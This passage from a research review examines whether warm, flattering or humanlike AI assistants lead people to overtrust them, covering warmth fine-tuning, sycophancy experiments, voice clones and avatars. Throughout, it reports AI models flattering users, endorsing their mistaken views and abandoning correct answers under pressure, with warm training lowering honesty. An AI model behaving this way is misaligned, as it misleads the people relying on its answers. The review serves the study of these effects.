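The third premise, that people respond more strongly to AI than to one another, does not hold as a general claim. The evidence supports narrower claims. People rate AI's written sympathy above that of strangers, including some trained ones, sometimes even when they know AI wrote it. They also felt closer to AI than to people when exchanging personal answers, but reliably only when they thought the AI was human. AI was about as good as a stranger at relieving loneliness immediately. It did worse than people when participants could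 choose who comforted them, and worse at reducing loneliness over two weeks.

All of these comparisons used strangers, and a friend of ten years would presumably be harder for AI to beat. But they also gave little weight to AI's availability at any hour, which matters most on the "unusual combination" reading.

AI can be supernormal even though the dose-response curve peaks, because a supernormal stimulus only has to produce a stronger response than the natural one at some point outside the natural range. The gull chicks' response to thicker rods also rose and then fell, as responses do in peak shift. The peak does show that adding warmth doesn't always strengthen the response.

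Whether AI's warmth is supernormal therefore depends on where people fall on the same scale, which Kirk and colleagues didn't measure. If ordinary friendly people are at about 0.2, then the peak at 0.5 is warmer than they are, as the third premise requires. If they are at 0.5, AI can match them, but more warmth wouldn't make it more likeable. If they are at 0.8, people like AI best when it is more reserved than a friend. Researchers could find out fairly easily by scoring messages between friends, and between strangers, with the rubric Kirk and colleagues used for AI models.

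Researchers have already measured relationship-seeking in 100 models released between 2023 and 2025. It rose by about one point a year on a ten-point scale, and the typical 2025 model matched a dose of about 0.28 on the trial's scale. The closest of the trial's five doses was 0.5, which people liked best and became most attached to. A company that tuned its model to please users would have no reason to go up to 1, where the model began to put people off. Its users would get a moderately friendly assistant whose manner wouldn't seem excessive enough to make them wary.

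## What a warm manner does to accuracy and trust

When researchers trained language models to write more warmly, the models gave more wrong answers. The effect of warmth on trust is less clear. People tend to trust a system that takes their side, but experiments have found little or no gain in trust when a system is only friendly.

Both findings bear on the fourth premise, that users trust AI more than its reliability warrants. The argument that warmth leads to overtrust depends on two claims, that warmth raises trust and that it leaves accuracy unchanged or lowers it. The experiments on these claims use typed text, so warmth here means only wording, such as kind phrases, praise, informal language and emojis.

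### Training models to be warmer

The main evidence on accuracy comes from Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher's *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (*Nature*, 2026). The researchers made warmer versions of five language models, ranging from the small Llama-8B to GPT-4o. They had GPT-4o rewrite the chatbot's 3,667 replies in 1,617 conversations that ChatGPT users had shared publicly, with instructions to make the replies warmer but keep the meaning and facts the same. They then fine-tuned each model on the rewritten conversations, continuing its training until it picked up the style.

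The original models' error rates ranged from 4% to 35% across four sets of questions with checkable answers. The warm models had higher error rates on all four sets.

| Questions | Rise in error rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Medical knowledge | 8.6 |
| Common falsehoods | 8.4 |
| Conspiracy theories | 5.4 |
| General knowledge | 4.9 |

The average rise was 7.4 points, but the paper's abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, presumably for particular models and conditions.

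Some warm answers are more evasive than false. The Oxford Internet Institute (2026), where the researchers work, gives the example of someone asking whether coughing can stop a heart attack. Most models call this a hoax, but a warmer one might begin by calling coughing "an interesting response".

Ibrahim and colleagues then added a personal remark to each question. When the user said they were sad, the gap between warm and original models grew to 11.9 points. It shrank to 5.2 when the user expressed admiration for the model. Remarks about anger, happiness or closeness made no reliable difference.

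They also added false beliefs to the questions, as in "What is the capital of France? I think the answer is London." This raised the error rate of both versions, but the warm models' rate was 11 points higher than the originals'. When the user also expressed an emotion, the gap was 12.1 points. The man with the blood pressure tablets had told his assistant about a rotten week and hinted at the answer he wanted, so his question resembled the ones on which warm models did worst.

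### Is warmth the cause?

Fine-tuning can damage a model whatever the examples contain, so Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of the larger models on the same conversations rewritten in a direct, concise and emotionally neutral "cold" style. The cold models did about as well as the originals or better, with error rates from 3 points higher to 13 points lower. Warm models also wrote shorter replies, but adjusting for length reduced the average rise in errors only from 7.4 points to 7.0.

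Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, object that this leaves out the most obvious comparison, a model trained on the same conversations with their original wording. They built a larger set of 15,870 conversations from the same public source and trained three small models on it, once with the original replies and once with warm ones. The table shows how far accuracy fell on the three tests both studies used, averaged over the three models.

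| Test | Fall after original wording (points) | Fall after warm wording (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Common falsehoods | 7 | 6 |
| General knowledge | 7 | 7 |
| Medical knowledge | 5 | 5 |

On these tests, warm wording lowered accuracy no more than ordinary wording did. Shi and colleagues attribute most of the loss to a mismatch between casual, many-turn conversations and single factual questions.

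The two studies may both be right about the models they tested. Shi and colleagues used nearly ten times as many conversations, and their models had only about 8 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted in training), far fewer than the models in the cold control. In the *Nature* study, the smallest model was also the only one whose warm version scored lower on a broad test of knowledge, which suggests that training damages small models more easily. Training the same large models on warm, cold and unaltered replies would show how much of the loss in accuracy is due to warmth.

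General damage also doesn't obviously explain why the warm models did even worse with sad users. But Shi and colleagues got mixed results when they added emotional remarks to questions. The remarks reduced the performance of a warm version of Llama more than that of the original on arithmetic, but less on medical reasoning.

Researchers can also make a model warmer without further training by using a system prompt, an instruction given before the conversation. In the *Nature* study, such prompts lowered accuracy less, and less consistently, than fine-tuning did. Shi and colleagues gave the same kind of instruction to GPT-4o-mini, and its score on general knowledge fell from 73% to 62%. For Llama-8B, the instruction halved the score on medical reasoning but raised the arithmetic score from 39% to 65%, perhaps because the long prompt helped the model organise its working. So warmth often lowers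 accuracy, but the effect varies greatly with the model and the task, and warmth can even raise accuracy.

### People trust systems that take their side

The best evidence that a pleasing manner raises trust concerns sycophancy, an AI system's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. Their 2025 version describes two experiments on how users respond.

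In the first study, 804 people read about a quarrel from a Reddit forum where readers had judged the poster to be in the wrong. They imagined themselves as the poster and read an AI reply that either endorsed the poster's actions or agreed with the forum. In the second, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a sycophantic or non-sycophantic model over eight rounds of chat.

Participants in both experiments rated the sycophantic replies about 9% higher in quality. They also trusted the sycophantic model more and were more willing to use it again. After the live chats, those who had talked to it were 25% more convinced they had been right and 10% less willing to make amends.

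In the first experiment, people therefore placed more trust in the reply that the forum's readers would have called wrong. This comes close to supporting the fourth premise, although a forum's verdict on a quarrel does not establish who was right. In the second experiment, nobody had judged the conflicts independently, so some participants may well have deserved the support they got.

*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments in which 3,285 people discussed four political topics with chatbots based on four language models. Chatbots instructed to validate people's views made people more extreme in those views and more certain of them. According to Particle.news' *New Studies Find Sycophantic Chatbots Boost User Certainty as Disempowerment Cases Rise*, disagreeable chatbots did not make people's views more moderate,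 and people enjoyed those conversations less and were less keen to return. The researchers also concluded that people show a "blindness to" sycophancy, as quoted in PsyPost's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average*.

Extra sycophancy brought no benefit in a study of a newer model, GPT-5.4-mini. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) used system prompts to create an objective version, which put accuracy before agreement, and two sycophantic versions. The baseline had no such prompt. When a simulated user kept pressing a wrong answer, the objective version was right 82% of the time, the baseline 60%, and the more sycophantic version 9%.

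Naveed and Fain then had 200 people discuss policy questions with one of the four versions, and 198 get feedback from one on emails they had written. People found the objective version less respectful and less satisfying than the other three, and less trustworthy than the baseline. But they trusted the sycophantic versions no more than the baseline. An ordinary assistant may already be so agreeable that a company would gain no trust by making it more sycophantic and would lose some by making it more accurate under pressure. The participants never saw the test questions, however, so the study doesn't show that anyone trusted a version they had caught being wrong.

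### A friendly tone without agreement

Two experiments from the same Dutch research group kept the content of a chatbot's answers fixed and changed only the tone. The first, *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026), gave 199 people six difficult factual questions, such as which South American country has the second-highest plant biodiversity after Brazil. The chatbot suggested an answer to each question, and three were wrong. The warm chatbot gave the same answers as the neutral one, but opened with "Amazing question!" and added emojis and an offer of further help. Participants could look anything up.

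People had about twice the odds of accepting a wrong answer from the warm chatbot (p = 0.03). Their odds of accepting a right answer were an estimated 1.9 times as high, just short of statistical significance. If both estimates are accurate, warmth made people accept more of the chatbot's answers, right or wrong, as the second link requires. But people who used the warm chatbot were not reliably less accurate on the questions it got wrong. One reason is that each question had four options, so people who rejected the chatbot's wrong answer could still choose another wrong one.

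The second experiment measured trust directly. In *Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026), 407 people in the UK read about an invented city planning a flood barrier. Experts recommended setting money aside for the project's risks, and participants said whether they would approve this budget and how confident they were in the experts. An AI assistant then argued that the experts had exaggerated the risks, and participants answered both questions again.

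Every version of the assistant used the same arguments. Half of the participants got a warm version, with greetings, emojis and praise for their questions. Independently of this, half got explanations that used analogies from their own job, studies or hobbies, a technique the researchers call contextualization.

Afterwards, participants rated two kinds of trust from 1 to 7. Emotional trust was how secure, comfortable and content they felt about relying on the assistant. Competent trust was whether they thought the assistant was honest and unbiased and had integrity, so despite its name, this measure mostly concerns honesty.

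Neither warmth nor contextualization had a significant effect on either kind of trust. The 95% confidence interval for the effect of warmth runs from about −0.3 to 0.3 points for emotional trust and from −0.3 to 0.2 for competent trust, which rules out a large benefit.

Warmth did affect persuasion, and on its own it made the assistant less persuasive.

| Assistant | Average fall in confidence in the experts (points out of 100) |
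|---|---|
| Neutral, no contextualization | 11.5 |
| Neutral, contextualized | 4.4 |
| Warm, no contextualization | 4.0 |
| Warm, contextualized | 8.2 |

The neutral assistant without contextualization did best, though not significantly better than the one with both features. Yazan and colleagues suggest that praise and tailoring may have looked like attempts to persuade, and that emojis may have made the assistant seem less competent. They did not test either explanation.

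The two kinds of trust had opposite relations to persuasion. With the other kind held equal, each extra point of competent trust went with a 3.5-point larger fall in confidence in the experts, while each extra point of emotional trust went with a 2.9-point smaller fall. For someone who scored a point higher on both, the fall would have been only about half a point larger. People who felt comfortable with the assistant but doubted its honesty may have seen it as pleasant but not worth following. Since participants rated their trust after deciding, we can't tell whether trust affected their decisions or the reverse.

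Tone made no detectable difference to reliance. Of the 291 people who had first approved the budget, 57% rejected it after talking to the assistant, and the share was between 54% and 60% for each of its four versions. Of the two kinds of trust, only competent trust predicted whether people ended up rejecting the budget, after adjusting for their first decision. People who said they were more familiar with AI were also more likely to reject it, and more agreeable people were less likely to.

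### Why the results differ

Warmth and flattery are easy to confuse because both are pleasant, but flattery tells people that they or their opinions are better than they are, and a warm manner doesn't have to. A nurse can be warm while telling a patient that he has been taking his tablets wrongly, and a chatbot can flatter him in a flat tone by telling him that his faulty reasoning is sound. When Cheng and colleagues varied whether replies sounded human or machine-like, the effects of sycophancy held in both styles, which suggests that people were responding mainly to the endorsement.

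*Personalized to Persuade* and *The Decision to Verify* both included a little flattery of the user's question, but not of the user's opinion. People may see through flattery of a question more easily. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) separates sycophancy into obsequiousness (fawning), excitement and uncritical agreement. Trust was lower when people found a chatbot obsequious (a correlation of about −0.3), higher when they found it excited (about 0.25), and almost unrelated to how uncritically it seemed to agree. This last result seems to conflict with the findings of Cheng and colleagues, but users who think a chatbot agreed because they were right would have no reason to call its agreement uncritical.

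Users also differ in what they want. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) examines online discussions of ChatGPT's sycophancy. About 10% expressed positive feelings about the sycophancy, and 1.3% described a loss of trust. One user had believed in a doomed project because ChatGPT praised it.

The manipulations also differed in strength. In the flood-barrier experiment, participants rated the neutral assistant's warmth at 4.5 out of 7 and the warm one's at 5.4. Adding a few emojis to an already polite assistant is a small change compared with taking the user's side in a quarrel. Participants also had no personal stake in an invented flood barrier, whereas people discussing their own conflicts had a reason to welcome support.

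A single session may also be too short for warmth to affect trust. But in Kirk and colleagues' month-long trial, warmer models raised reliance only slightly. If repeated warmth builds trust, it seems to do so slowly, at least in the first month.

### A worked example

Overtrust can grow even if warmth adds no trust. Suppose a model is right 80% of the time, and its users accept 85% of its answers, right or wrong, because they can't tell the difference. Training then makes the model warmer but lowers its accuracy to 70%, and users still accept 85%.

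| Per 100 answers | Original model | Warm model |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 20 | 30 |
| Wrong answers accepted (85%) | 17 | 25.5 |
| Right answers accepted (85%) | 68 | 59.5 |

Users accept 8.5 more wrong answers per 100 after the change. They behave as before, but their acceptance rate now exceeds accuracy by 15 points instead of 5. If errors rose by 7.4 points, the average increase that Ibrahim and colleagues measured, users would accept about 6 more wrong answers per 100. With the 11.9-point gap for sad users, they would accept about 10 more.

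If users can spot some errors, the result depends on which of their acceptance rates stay the same. Suppose they accept 95% of right answers and 45% of wrong ones, which also makes 85% overall for the original model. If those two rates stay the same with the warm model, then out of every 100 answers they accept 13.5 wrong ones instead of 9, and their overall acceptance falls to 80%. That fall would be a sign that they had partly noticed the change. If overall acceptance instead stayed at 85% and they still accepted 95% of right answers, they would be accepting 18.5 wrong ones, more than twice as many as with the original model.

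The link between warmth and trust matters less than it seems. A null result on trust, like the one in *Personalized to Persuade*, is reassuring only if the warm model is as accurate as the neutral one. Accuracy wasn't at issue in that experiment because the scenario had no correct answer.

### Must warmth cost accuracy?

The trade-off between warmth and accuracy may not be permanent, because two of its possible causes lie in the training data, which developers can change. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that models may have learned the trade-off from human writing, since people tell white lies and soften hard truths to keep a relationship pleasant. Another possible cause is that the people who rate answers during training may reward warmth over correctness. The researchers suggest rewarding warmth and accuracy together, or training on examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as the replies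 of skilled therapists.

Some results suggest that a model can be made warmer without becoming less accurate. Shi and colleagues trained their three models on 4,803 warm replies to questions like those in the tests, instead of on casual conversations. Accuracy on common falsehoods, general knowledge and medical knowledge changed by no more than 3 points for any model. However, they did not train a neutral version on the same questions, so practice on similar material may have hidden a loss of accuracy caused by warmth. They also found that a system prompt telling GPT-4o-mini to be warm about feelings and direct about facts kept its arithmetic score within about a point of normal and gave it the best general-knowledge score of the eight prompts they tried.

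*Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) offers a geometric account of a related problem, in which training models to be warm makes them more willing to comply with unsafe requests. Suppose warmth and compliance are each a direction in the space of a model's activations, with an angle θ between them. Moving the model one unit towards warmth then also moves it cos θ units towards compliance. If the directions are at right angles, cos θ is zero and moving towards warmth doesn't affect compliance. Training with a low-agreeableness persona made four models both warmer and safer than before, although their scores on a broad knowledge test fell modestly.

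The warm training that had kept the three models' factual accuracy intact still made them less honest under pressure. Shi and colleagues tested whether the models would contradict their own beliefs when a prompt pushed them to, and found that the training lowered their honesty scores from 50% to 27%, from 31% to 22% and from 68% to 55%. Matching the tone to the subject did better, raising one model's score by 20 points and lowering the other two by 8 and 6.

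Some loss of perceived warmth may also be impossible to train away. Naveed and Fain told their objective version to stay respectful, and people still found it less respectful than the others. Being contradicted may feel cold, however kindly the system does it. If so, warmth and accuracy conflict only when the user doesn't want to hear the answer, and on most questions a model can be as warm as its developers like without being wrong more often. The man's assistant could have sympathised about his week and then told him to ring the pharmacist before he stopped the tablets, though he might have liked that answer a little less.

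## What voices, faces and avatars add

An AI that speaks or shows a face can seem more human and more pleasant than one that only types. There is less evidence that a voice or face changes what people believe, and the main experiments did not measure whether people act on the AI's advice.

The studies of warm wording used typed text, but the man with the blood pressure tablets hears his assistant's unhurried voice. Researchers need to keep the words the same to find out what the voice contributes. If a chatbot with a cheerful voice also says kinder things, they can't tell whether people are responding to the voice or the words.

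### Four weeks of text or voice

One trial shows how hard it is to vary a chatbot's voice while keeping its words the same. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, had 981 people use ChatGPT (GPT-4o) for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal topics, non-personal topics or topics of their choice. System prompts made the neutral voice more professional and the engaging one more expressive and responsive.

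Questionnaires measured four outcomes: loneliness, time spent socialising with people, problematic use (excessive or compulsive use of the chatbot) and emotional dependence. Emotional dependence covers distress at being separated from the chatbot and a feeling of needing it, so it overlaps with attachment. The table shows the differences between voice and text users at the end of the month, adjusted for how long they used the chatbot each day. A negative number means voice users fared better.

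| Outcome and scale | Neutral voice | Engaging voice |
|---|---|---|
| Loneliness (1–4) | −0.04 | −0.03 |
| Emotional dependence (1–5) | −0.07 | −0.11 |
| Problematic use (1–5) | −0.03 | −0.04 |

People who talked to a voice were very slightly less lonely and less dependent than people who typed for the same length of time. There was little dependence to reduce, since the average dependence score after the first week was 1.45 on a scale that starts at 1.

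People with the engaging voice talked for an average of 6.2 minutes a day, compared with 5.6 for the neutral voice and 4.4 for text. If a voice does harm by keeping people talking, the adjustment for time will hide that harm.

In all three groups, people who spent more time with the chatbot each day ended the month lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable. The advantages of voice faded with longer use, and the neutral voice then appeared worse than text. As daily use rose, socializing fell faster and problematic use grew faster among neutral-voice users than among text users. But the researchers did not assign anyone to heavy use, and loneliness may have led some people to use the chatbot more. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show whether any of the three versions was better or worse than not using one.

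The trial's three versions differed in what they said as well as in voice. An automated classifier judged 47% of the text version's messages to be empathetic, compared with 43% for the engaging voice and 29% for the neutral one. Text users revealed more about themselves, perhaps because typing is more private than speaking aloud. In 14% of its messages, the engaging voice missed signs that a user was uncomfortable, compared with 3% for text, possibly because it sometimes interrupted people. If text produced slightly more dependence, its more empathetic wording could be the reason.

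Ordinary use seems to suggest the opposite. OpenAI and MIT also analysed nearly 40 million ChatGPT conversations, and The Decoder's *Advanced voice feature draws heavy ChatGPT users into emotional bonds, study finds* reports that emotional bonds developed mainly in a small group of heavy voice users. But those people had chosen voice themselves, and may have been the ones most inclined to bond with a chatbot. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) reports that 70% of the trial's participants had never used ChatGPT's voice mode before, and that participants received $100 for finishing. Many of them would probably never have become heavy voice users on their own.

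### The same script in a different voice

In a cleaner comparison within the trial, Fang and colleagues randomly gave each voice user a male- or female-sounding voice. Users given a voice of the opposite gender to their own ended the month 0.17 points lonelier and 0.16 points more emotionally dependent. Both differences are larger than any in the table. However, the researchers tested many personal characteristics in this exploratory analysis, so some of the results may be due to chance.

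A much larger experiment found that the gender of a voice had no overall effect on persuasion. For *The Sound of Persuasion*, researchers at Brigham Young University had 4,300 people talk by phone to AI agents that tried to change their views on a political topic. The agents all used the same prompt, and each was randomly assigned a male-sounding or female-sounding voice. However, only the female-sounding agents were somewhat less persuasive when they took positions that clashed with gender stereotypes.

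This is good evidence about belief, because the researchers randomised the voice and kept the rhetorical strategy the same. It suggests that a voice can affect persuasion through what listeners expect of a speaker who sounds that way. But the study compared two AI voices, so it can't show whether an AI is more persuasive when it speaks than when it types, or whether a human caller would have been more persuasive.

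Intonation may matter more than gender. *Examining the persuasiveness of text and voice agents* (2025), an Amsterdam experiment with 212 people, used an agent that recommended a camera by text, in a standard synthetic voice, or in a voice whose intonation was adjusted to what the user already knew. People adjust their intonation this way without thinking. If a customer asks which camera is lightest, a shop assistant will stress the camera's name, which is new to the customer, and say "lightest" more quietly.

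People who heard the matched intonation liked the brand more than people who read text, because the agent seemed more human and its advice more personal. This is one of the few direct comparisons of voice with text. It favours voice, though earlier comparisons gave mixed results. The study measured what people said about a brand after one conversation. They didn't have to buy the camera, and the study didn't compare the agent with a human salesperson.

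To test what a human voice adds, researchers can give some people a recording and others its transcript. *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* (Lavan, Irvine and colleagues, 2025) cites two such findings. People who heard the speaker, rather than reading the transcript, judged job candidates more employable and were less likely to dehumanise an opponent in a disagreement. A voice seems to make people think better of the speaker's mind, and Lavan and colleagues suspect that an AI voice would have the same effect if it sounded human enough.

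### Can a spoken AI out-persuade a person?

In the clearest comparison of AI and human spoken persuasion, from 2024, the AI was less persuasive. Willison (2024) quotes the results from OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), a safety report on the model. More than 3,800 people in US states without a close Senate race heard either recorded clips or live conversations. The AI's clips shifted opinions 78% as much as human clips did, and its conversations 65% as much as human conversations.

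GPT-4o is now retired, and newer models might do better. But speech may also remove the advantage AI gets in text from writing quickly and at length. In a typical conversation, the AI models Hackenburg and colleagues tested wrote about 1,750 words over six replies. Each reply would take about two minutes to say aloud, and few people would listen to six of them.

Actual spoken conversations are much shorter. In *The AI's Poker Face* (Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues, 2026), people talked to GPT-4o for about ten minutes, and the two sides together said about 1,310 words. The researchers capped the length of the AI's replies, as any designer of a pleasant voice assistant probably would. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited their typed AI to a human pace and length, it was no longer more persuasive than coached debaters. A spoken AI might therefore be about as persuasive as a skilled human speaker,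 but testing that would require comparing a current model with human speakers in the same experiment.

Spoken AI can persuade people. Frantzi and colleagues asked 616 people in the UK to rate feminism on a scale from 0 (has not gone far enough) to 10 (has gone too far). Some then talked to an AI instructed to defend one of these positions, and others to an AI with no assigned position. A control group recorded their own views aloud. Compared with the control group, the AI that argued "not far enough" moved people 0.96 points towards that position, and the AI that argued "too far" moved them 0.38 points towards that one. The AI with no assigned position moved people 0.37 points towards "not far enough".

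*A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (Moore, Goodman and colleagues, 2026) found that a newer model, GPT-5, was also persuasive in speech. Only 24 people took part in the spoken version, and they could read a transcript as they went along. Neither experiment had human persuaders.

Frantzi and colleagues also looked at whether a sycophantic manner made the spoken AI more persuasive. A second AI model classified at least 87% of the transcripts in each group as sycophantic, meaning that the spoken AI flattered the user or softened its disagreement so much that it hardly challenged them. People in those conversations felt that the AI agreed with them more and was more persuasive, and they enjoyed the conversation more, but their opinions changed no more than those of people in the other conversations.

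This is a weak test because only about 40 of the 452 conversations lacked sycophancy. The 95% confidence interval for its effect on opinion runs from about −0.5 to 0.4 points, which is wide enough to include an effect as large as the one from arguing "too far". The researchers also didn't assign sycophancy at random, so people who enjoyed the conversation may have drawn more of it from the AI. Still, sycophancy's association with liking was strong, while its association with belief was close to zero. Experiments with human speakers have found the same pattern.

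### Cloned voices

Listeners can hardly tell a good voice clone from a recording of a real person. Lavan and colleagues used a commercially available tool to clone the voices of 40 speakers, each from about four minutes of speech. They also generated 40 generic AI voices that were not copies of anyone. Fifty people heard the human recordings mixed with the generic voices, and another 50 heard the same recordings mixed with the clones. Both groups rated how trustworthy and dominant each voice sounded, from 0 to 100. The researchers waited until after the ratings to tell listeners that some of the voices were AI and ask which ones.

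| Voices | Judged human | Trustworthiness | Dominance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human, heard with generic AI voices | 81% | 53.8 | 40.4 |
| Generic AI | 41% | 57.9 | 58.1 |
| Human, heard with clones | 62% | 57.1 | 44.0 |
| Clones | 58% | 58.9 | 49.4 |

People rated the generic AI voices about four points more trustworthy than the human ones, a small but statistically significant difference. They rated the cloned voices less than two points above the human ones, which could be chance. People trusted the generic voices most even though those voices sounded the least real, so trust evidently didn't depend on sounding human.

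The human voices may have been easy to beat, because they came from ordinary people reading sentences aloud, and Lavan and colleagues had edited out their breaths and hesitations. People use generic AI voices to narrate audiobooks and advertisements, so a professional narrator might be a fairer comparison. Listeners also rated only single sentences about rainbows, which contained no advice to trust or distrust.

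Like Ross-Smith's gull chicks, listeners responded to a stimulus differently depending on what accompanied it. They judged the same human recordings to be human 81% of the time when these were mixed with generic AI voices, but 62% of the time when they were mixed with AI voice clones. A third group, which heard all three kinds, judged 72% of the human voices, 70% of the clones and 39% of the generic voices to be human.

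Voice clones can also pass for a particular person. In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (2024), listeners heard pairs of clips and said whether the same person was speaking in both. When one clip was real and the other was a clone of that speaker, the typical listener said yes 83% of the time, compared with 11% when the clips came from two different people with similar voices.

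Listeners seem to rely on the wrong signs to identify AI voices. *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026) reports that people who heard 16 clips of simulated scam calls did worse than chance at telling AI from human callers. They listened for pauses, hesitations and emotion, which speech generators can now imitate. This is a serious problem for anyone who might get a scam call that imitates a relative's voice, but it matters less for the man with the tablets, who knows his assistant is a machine.

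An AI voice could be supernormal by adapting to the listener. Jaggy, Schwan and Meyerhoff (2025), in *AI-determined similarity increases likability and trustworthiness of human voices*, found that people rated human voices as more likeable and trustworthy when the voices resembled their own. An assistant could in principle use a short recording to make a voice to suit each customer, which a pharmacist can't do. This would fit the second premise, that AI can supply cues no person can sustain. The experiments measured only what people thought of the voices, so we don't know whether an assistant that sounded like its users would persuade more of them to stop taking their tablets.

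### Faces and the uncanny valley

In 2022, Sophie Nightingale and Hany Farid found that people rated AI-generated faces as slightly more trustworthy than photographs of real ones. Other researchers have found that people also judge AI faces to be human more often than they do real faces, an effect called hyperrealism. Lavan and colleagues did not find the same effect when they tested voices, although a few voice clones sounded more real than the original speakers.

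Lavan and colleagues also give a reason for caution about hyperrealism: participants in a 2023 study by Miller and colleagues judged real faces to be human only about half the time. Realistic AI faces may have made them doubt the real ones, just as voice clones made listeners doubt human voices. Researchers also tend to leave AI images with obvious errors out of these studies, so the results apply to well-chosen faces rather than to everything a generator produces.

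The trust result has a proper human benchmark and meets the first three conditions for a supernormal stimulus, although the response is only slightly stronger. It is less clear whether it meets the fourth condition, that the cue no longer comes with its usual benefit. If a trustworthy-looking face is a poor guide to character among people too, the cue offered little benefit to begin with. These ratings are also first impressions of a still picture, whereas an assistant's face would move and talk, and after a year its user would have much more than its features to judge it by.

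A talking avatar can also look wrong. In 1970 the Japanese roboticist Masahiro Mori suggested that people like robots more as they become more humanlike, until the robots look almost human. At that point the remaining differences become disturbing and liking drops sharply. It recovers when the robot looks fully human. This dip is called the uncanny valley.

One common explanation is that people dislike a mismatch, such as lifelike skin around eyes that don't move properly. Lavan and colleagues similarly mention that people may become frustrated with an assistant that sounds human but doesn't behave like a person. On this explanation, an avatar is harder to get right than a voice because its lips, eyes and timing all have to match its speech.

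To show an uncanny valley, researchers need at least three levels of realism: something plainly artificial, something almost human that people like less, and something fully human that they like more. Many comparisons have only two. Earlier studies, for example, found that people preferred human voices to synthetic ones, which would also be true if liking simply rose with realism. Lavan and colleagues' generic voices fit neither pattern well, since people found them less real than human voices but more trustworthy. Kirk and colleagues found that their warmest model was less engaging than a moderately warm one, but that model communicated only through text, so a slightly wrong face or voice can't have caused the dip.

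Mori's idea suggests that adding human features may not always increase trust. If the man's assistant were given a slightly unnatural face, he might like it less and check its advice more often. Ratings of photographs can't test this, because they leave out movement. A better test would compare how people respond to the same advice from an avatar, from the avatar's voice alone, and from a person on a video call.

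### Video and good listening

In *The (minimal) persuasive advantage of political video over text*, Wittenberg, Tappin and colleagues compared video and text versions of political messages from human speakers. Video made people more likely to believe that the events presented had really happened, but it was only slightly better than text at changing their attitudes or what they intended to do. If the same is true of AI, a realistic avatar might convince people that it means what it says without making its arguments much more persuasive.

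Much of the appeal of a face-to-face conversation is that the other person responds, which a recorded message can't do. *Listen for a change?* tested this responsiveness separately. Professional canvassers held ten-minute video conversations about unauthorised immigration with 1,485 people in the US. The study randomised whether the canvasser told a persuasive story about an undocumented immigrant and whether they listened to the other person's opinions attentively and without judgment, so people could get the story, the listening, both or neither.

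The story reduced prejudice and changed people's views on policy, and the effect lasted at least five weeks. Good listening made people think better of the canvasser and consider the issue more carefully, but it didn't make the story more effective. This is evidence that people can like a speaker more without being more persuaded, and it is stronger than the correlation in Frantzi and colleagues' experiment because the researchers randomised the listening.

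Neither study involved AI, and both dealt with political opinions, which people may have held for years and have reasons to defend. The man asking about blood pressure drugs has no settled opinion and wants an answer, so he might give more weight to how kind or confident the speaker seems.

### Enjoyment and perceived risk

A survey of 277 voice assistant users by Andrew Chen of the University of Kansas and colleagues suggests how liking an assistant could turn into misplaced trust. According to KU News' *Humanlike design of AI voice assistants helps users disregard security risks* (2026), people who found their assistant more humanlike enjoyed it more, and those who enjoyed it more saw less security risk and were less inclined to stop using it. The human qualities had little direct link with perceived risk once enjoyment was taken into account. Chen thinks people who can't see how a system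 works use their feelings about it as a guide.

This finding is closer to overtrust than any rating of a voice clip, because a humanlike voice doesn't make an assistant more secure. But the study also has the weakest design. Chen's team did not assign users a more or less humanlike assistant, and they relied entirely on users' own answers. People who like their assistant may describe it as humanlike, enjoyable and safe because they like it. The researchers also didn't compare perceived risk with actual risk, so users who worried less may have judged the risk correctly.

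Fang and colleagues found a similar link in their four-week trial, where people who trusted the chatbot more were also more emotionally dependent on it. They measured trust at the end, so dependence could have led to trust instead of the other way round.

None of these studies measured reliance in the strict sense, by recording whether people followed advice that was sometimes wrong. A fairly simple experiment could do this by giving people the same medical answers, some of them wrong, and randomly assigning them to read the answers or hear them from a flat AI voice, a kind AI voice, an avatar or a friendly person. If people who heard the kind AI voice checked fewer of the wrong answers than people who read them, the voice itself would be causing overtrust. The human group would show whether an AI voice caused more overtrust than a friendly person giving the same answers.

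## Whether users can match their trust to an AI's reliability

People can adjust their trust in an AI when they learn from a source outside the conversation whether its answers were right. In one set of experiments, participants without that feedback followed an assistant that was always wrong about as often as they followed one that was always right. They had first used the assistant only minutes before, so fondness for it can't explain the result.

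### What it means to be calibrated

The idea of matching trust to what a system can do comes from research on autopilots and other automation. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) describes cases in which people trusted a system too much or too little. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to notice a navigation fault, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Some paper mill operators made the opposite mistake and rejected automated controllers that could have helped them.

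Lee and See add two finer measures. Resolution is how closely trust follows differences in capability. A user has poor resolution if they trust a system that is right 60% of the time almost as much as one that is right 95% of the time. Specificity is how much trust depends on the particular task or occasion. With good specificity, the man with the blood pressure tablets would trust his assistant about train times but not about drugs, and would trust it less on an evening when it had misheard the name of his tablets.

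Researchers often just count how often people follow a system's advice. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) points out that they use largely the same measures for calibrated trust and appropriate reliance, although the two are distinct. The count can mislead because someone may follow advice as often as it is right and still follow some advice that is wrong.

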